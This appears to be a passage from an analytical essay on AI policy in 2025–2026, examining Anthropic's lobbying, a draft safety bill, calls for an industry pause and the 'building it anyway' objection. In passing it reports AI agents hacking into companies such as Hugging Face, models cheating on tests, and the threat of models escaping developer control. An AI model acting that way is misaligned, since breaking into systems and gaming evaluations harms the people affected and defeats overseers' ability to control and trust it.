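Sacks left his White House role on 26 March 2026, when his time as a special government employee, a post limited to 130 days' work a year, ran out. Bose reported for Reuters that Sacks would co-chair the president's science and technology council. In August, on the *All-In* podcast, Sacks again accused Amodei of using fear to obtain rules that only Anthropic could easily meet.

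Amodei answered on X that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies while giving smaller competitors an advantage. Sacks replied that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that issue driving licences. He wrote that models would wait in line for approval while China faced no such constraint. Kahn thought the comparison weakened Sacks's argument, since most people want drivers to have licences. He conceded that restaurant chains find regulation easier than small restaurants do, but pointed out that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 places to eat.

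SB 53 requires no approval, so the queue describes it poorly. It better describes what Anthropic was asking for by 2026. That June, the company called for mandatory independent safety tests of the most powerful models, a measure Clark had described as "extremely costly" in March 2025. Testing has a much larger fixed cost than publishing a document, so the cutoff for the exemption matters more.

A draft bill reported in October shows what AI law Anthropic would write itself. On the 16th, Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) relayed the news that the company had been showing the draft to members of Congress. As *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) notes, the 37-page text doesn't mention Anthropic, but Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, confirmed that Anthropic had shared it.

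The draft would make the Commerce Department the regulator and require outside evaluations every 180 days. It keeps a $500 million revenue test but lowers the computing threshold to 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's. The evaluators would register with Commerce, and the company they assess could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The court could then suspend the model for an initial 45 days.

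The bill would also have overridden the state laws that Anthropic had helped to pass. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the affected areas as public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting, which make up most of SB 53. States would have kept their laws on child safety and civil rights, among others. Hashim adds that the draft would have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds, whereas the FRONTIER Act, a rival bipartisan bill, would override much the same state laws without blocking such suspensions.

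The draft infuriated safety advocates. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had co-sponsored SB 53, said it made him "viscerally angry" and would probably make it even harder for a court to restrict a frontier model. Hashim complained that evaluators could certify themselves and that Commerce could never set standards for them, so only Congress could tighten the rules.

Cimino's reply appears in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). He wrote that preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like", that the damage thresholds came from California law, and that the power to halt a model needed safeguards against abuse. He promised to revise the preemption wording to clarify that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model.

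The draft is bad evidence for Sacks's specific charge. He had accused Anthropic of fomenting state laws and of wanting rules too strict for anyone else to follow, but the draft would have cancelled several state laws and drew most of its criticism for being too weak. It is much better evidence for capture in the broader sense of a company shaping regulation to suit itself, because the limits on blocking a model would protect Anthropic along with every other frontier developer. Hashim, partly sympathetic, explains the draft as Anthropic protecting itself from a "capricious executive branch" that had targeted it. The administration had restricted foreign access to one of Anthropic's models that June. But self-protection is also a business interest, and Anthropic wrote it into a draft safety law.

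## Clark's position in 2026 and the objection that Anthropic still builds what it fears

In October 2025 Clark wanted the public to force AI companies to disclose more. On 4 June 2026 he and his colleague Marina Favaro went further in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, arguing that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier AI development. They worried that if models built their own successors, faults that are rare in today's models could carry over from one generation to the next, becoming more common and harder to understand until people lost control.

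That week Clark told the BBC that the industry had a "gas pedal" but no "brake pedal". Islam and Hays noted in *We need to stop AI developing without humans, says Anthropic co-founder* that he didn't explain how to build one. He compared AI to the oil boom of a century ago, when new rules meant people no longer had to worry about the oil barons' personalities. On The Interview's *Jack Clark, Anthropic co-founder* (2026), he imagined taking the benefits for biology and medicine while pausing AI research. Such a pause would limit medicine to the benefits existing models could deliver and delay any others.

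Anthropic had earlier avoided asking for binding rules. In a June essay, Amodei explained that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take. By that reasoning, it made sense to ask for disclosure first, because it would provide the missing information.

### What a pause would need

Clark and Favaro wrote, more specifically than Clark had said on television, that a pause would require several well-funded labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and each to check that the others had stopped. Somebody would also have to decide what triggers the pause and what ends it. They pointed to nuclear arms treaties as a precedent but thought AI would be harder, because "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" and a lab that secretly carried on could take the lead. They expected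 Anthropic to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

OpenAI wanted governments to decide the pace, according to *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026). Antitrust law is also a problem, because it restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, and a joint pause looks a lot like one. A contributor to Lawfare argued that uncertainty about the law already discourages labs from cooperating on safety.

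Support for a slowdown still grew over the summer. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 employees of leading labs asked the US government in July to help build the tools for a slowdown. In September Clark told NPR that slowing AI was a "collective action problem", meaning that everyone might gain from slowing down but nobody wants to go first.

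On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) lists the essay's three steps, which appear in the last three rows below.

| Date | Request | Could Anthropic do its part alone? |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Companies share economic data, monitor for harm and publish details of misaligned systems | Yes |
| June 2026 | Labs gain the means to verify a joint slowdown | No |
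| September 2026 | Companies give outside evaluators a place inside their operations | Yes |
| September 2026 | Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | No |
| September 2026 | Democracies seek agreement with authoritarian governments | No |

Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*, points out that only the embedded evaluators were a commitment. Most of the requests added in 2026 depend on other people, so it is harder to hold Anthropic to them. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported that the heads of rival companies did at least back the call. They included Elon Musk, who had endorsed Sacks's attack on Anthropic a year earlier.

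### The lecture to the IMF

On 17 October Clark gave the Per Jacobsson lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. He told the economists and officials that "the singularity is here," according to the text he published two days later in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). He took the term from the writer Vernor Vinge, who in 1993 described a point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and existing models of the world stop working.

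Much of his evidence came from test results. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, the best score had risen from 2 to 94 percent in under two years. He also described a test of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first scored in the high eighties, but its responses disputed some of the official answers. The physicists rechecked their calculations, found subtle errors in several, and eventually gave it 49 out of 50.

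These results show that AI can solve very hard problems, but Clark's claim was about the pace of science as a whole, which no exam measures. He himself warned that a large number of new drugs would be of little use if only a few could be tested.

His economic forecast is also more modest than the word "singularity" suggests. Clark said US output could reach $44 trillion by 2030 if AI could do a broad range of tasks alone and businesses adopted it quickly. Output was roughly $31 trillion in 2025, so reaching that figure would require growth of about 7 percent a year, or nearer 5 percent if the figure includes ordinary inflation. In 2025 he had told Tyler Cowen to expect annual growth of 3 to 5 percent in a decade. His timeline has changed more than his growth forecast. In *Import AI 476*, published shortly before the lecture, he wrote that AI fully capable of building its successors was now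 more likely to arrive in 2027 than in 2028.

Clark told the audience that he would concentrate on the benefits, and he promised readers of his newsletter more about the risks in later issues. He still mentioned the danger of biological and cyber weapons, and said people could lose control of the technology if labs left AI research to AI without enough oversight. Near the end he said AI "has danger woven into it" and asked for restraint and "unusual and serious rules".

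He urged governments to build laboratories, robots and data centres now, but also "to go slowly and deliberately on developing the technology itself". These requests are in tension. In June he and Favaro had written that once AI could build its successors, how fast it improved would depend largely on the available computing power. More data centres would then make AI improve faster, unless a way to slow it down was already in place.

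In Bangkok, he also recalled being frightened of overpopulation and climate change as a teenager, and said technology had improved the odds. His story at The Curve had been about a childhood fear of creatures in the dark, and he had said AI turned out to be a real one. In Bangkok he spoke of "appropriate caution" rather than the "appropriate fear" of the 2025 title.

### "Building it anyway"

Derek Thompson put the objection in the title of his March interview with Clark, *Anthropic Thinks AI Might Destroy the Economy. It's Building It Anyway* (Thompson, 2026). Liron Shapira, who also makes this objection, believes Anthropic's staff are sincerely worried and thinks they should therefore stop. The investor Keith Rabois doubted that they were worried, arguing in October 2025 that if Anthropic believed its own rhetoric about safety, it could shut down and lobby afterwards.

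In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to quit in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Coxon's resignation weighs against Rabois's view because it suggests that at least some of the fear inside the company was real enough to give up a job for.

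Anthropic replies that others would continue if it stopped alone. Clark and Favaro wrote that a pause by one lab "accomplishes much less" than a joint one because it would mainly change who is in front. Amodei (2026) added in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI would deny people its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. If he is right, Rabois's inference fails, because someone who fears AI has no reason to make a sacrifice that achieves nothing.

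### Whether the reply holds

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle from game theory. Each lab does better by racing whatever the others do, although they would all prefer that everyone slowed down. But Anthropic's promise implies different preferences, ranked below from best (1) to worst (4).

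| Outcome for one lab | Prisoner's dilemma | Implied by Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|---|
| It races while rivals slow down | 1 | 2 |
| Everyone slows down | 2 | 1 |
| Everyone races | 3 | 3 |
| It slows down while rivals race | 4 | 4 |

Game theorists call the version in the last column an assurance game. A lab with those preferences will slow down if it trusts the others to do so, so the main obstacle is verification. If the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma instead, verification isn't enough, and somebody has to punish the labs that race. Public statements can't show which game the labs are in, because a lab that planned to cheat would also promise to slow down.

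The labs have shown that they can stop briefly without waiting for one another. Axios reported that OpenAI paused training after one of its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported a partial pause at Anthropic in September. But both pauses were responses to particular incidents, and a short pause is far easier for a lab than a long one.

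A permanent halt by Anthropic would delay progress at the frontier by roughly the length of the company's lead, plus any extra time rivals took because they felt less pressure. If Anthropic were four months ahead, OpenAI or Google would catch up in about four months and carry on. This is a reasonable argument that stopping alone would cause only a short delay, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's presence makes AI safer.

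Anthropic lowers the overall risk only if it makes its rivals more careful or takes the place of somebody worse. If three companies each have an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined risk is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14.3 percent. A fourth company with a risk of only 1 percent raises the total to about 15.1 percent, however good its intentions. To offset this, it would have to reduce each rival's risk from 5 to about 4.7 percent. The figures are invented, but they suggest that even a small influence on rivals could justify Anthropic's existence, or undo that justification if it made everyone hurry.

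Some evidence suggests that Anthropic is a bad influence on its rivals. Clark told the IMF that Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of academic knowledge, and the company with the best model puts pressure on others to catch up. Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, and OpenAI released a competitor, Codex, within months. OpenAI might well have released Codex anyway. Better evidence would be internal documents showing that a rival moved up a release or cut short its safety tests because of a Claude launch.

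The claim that Anthropic has a good influence on its rivals needs similar proof. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. Embedded evaluators are a fair test of the idea, because rivals could copy them without waiting for a law. Anthropic also may not be the most careful company in every respect. In Gray Swan's tests, OpenAI's best model cheated less often than Anthropic's.

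In November, Amodei (2026) gave a broader answer in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, since the size of the risk depends on what builders and governments choose to do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei mostly asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei is surely right that choices affect the risk, but good choices might still leave it too high, and Anthropic controls only its own choices.

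By June investors valued Anthropic at nearly $1 trillion, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Clark told the BBC that he wasn't warning people in order to impress customers. He may well be sincere, but a company with that much money at stake has a strong reason to believe it should keep building AI. In his newsletter he wrote that he was trying to be clear about his "own culpability".

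### Who counts as an optimist

Clark's opponents didn't adopt his use of "optimist" for anyone who expects powerful AI, for good or ill. In January 2026 Sacks used "pessimism" in its usual sense when he blamed it for endangering America's lead in AI. Clark could therefore be an optimist by his own definition and still be one of the pessimists Sacks was criticizing.

In August, the investor Gavin Baker made the more specific complaint that Amodei was feeding the public's dislike of AI, which had contributed to opposition to new data centres (Fortune, 2026). Amodei agreed that the public's negative view was a big problem but denied that he had been too gloomy, and he blamed social media clips for exaggerating what he said (Fortune, 2026). People could also judge AI by its products, so it is hard to say how much of their opinion came from either man.

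In his January essay "The Adolescence of Technology", Amodei criticised some warnings about AI for using language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction", SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. He didn't entirely avoid such language himself, and in the same essay called AI a "rite of passage" that would test humanity as a species.

Clark's word "creature" comes close to what he was criticising. The monster in the bedroom belongs to horror stories, and the claim that disbelievers are "guaranteed to lose" is religious because it makes belief itself the route to safety. But researchers can check his underlying claim that developers can't fully explain or predict what they train. The IMF lecture also mixes the two, using a term that science fiction made popular alongside test scores that anyone can look up.

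### The debate and the crisis he predicted

A year after Clark's talk, the public mood was close to the anxiety he had described. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, AP-NORC's October 2026 poll, found that 64 percent of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8 percent thought development was too slow. Polls can't show whether his talk contributed to this mood.

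Clark's prediction of a crisis is harder to judge, because he gave no date and didn't say how bad it would be. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), state lawmakers called the year's cheating and break-ins by AI agents "a warning shot to us all". Some of those agents were Claude models, so Clark's own company contributed to the crisis he had predicted.

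Clark had also said that a crisis would give policymakers cover for "more ambitious things". The White House moved unsteadily in that direction, though Trump continued to oppose binding rules. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Two weeks later he signed a set of voluntary commitments with AI companies, and in early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

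Journalists and critics quoted Clark's phrase "a real and mysterious creature" in the weeks after the talk, but there is little evidence that it became a common way to describe AI. Clark didn't use "creature" in the June article or the IMF lecture, though the lecture's title, "Inside the Event Horizon", recalls the black hole in his 2025 announcement. Pachocki's title, "An Alien Mind", is a similar image, but there is no evidence that he got it from Clark.
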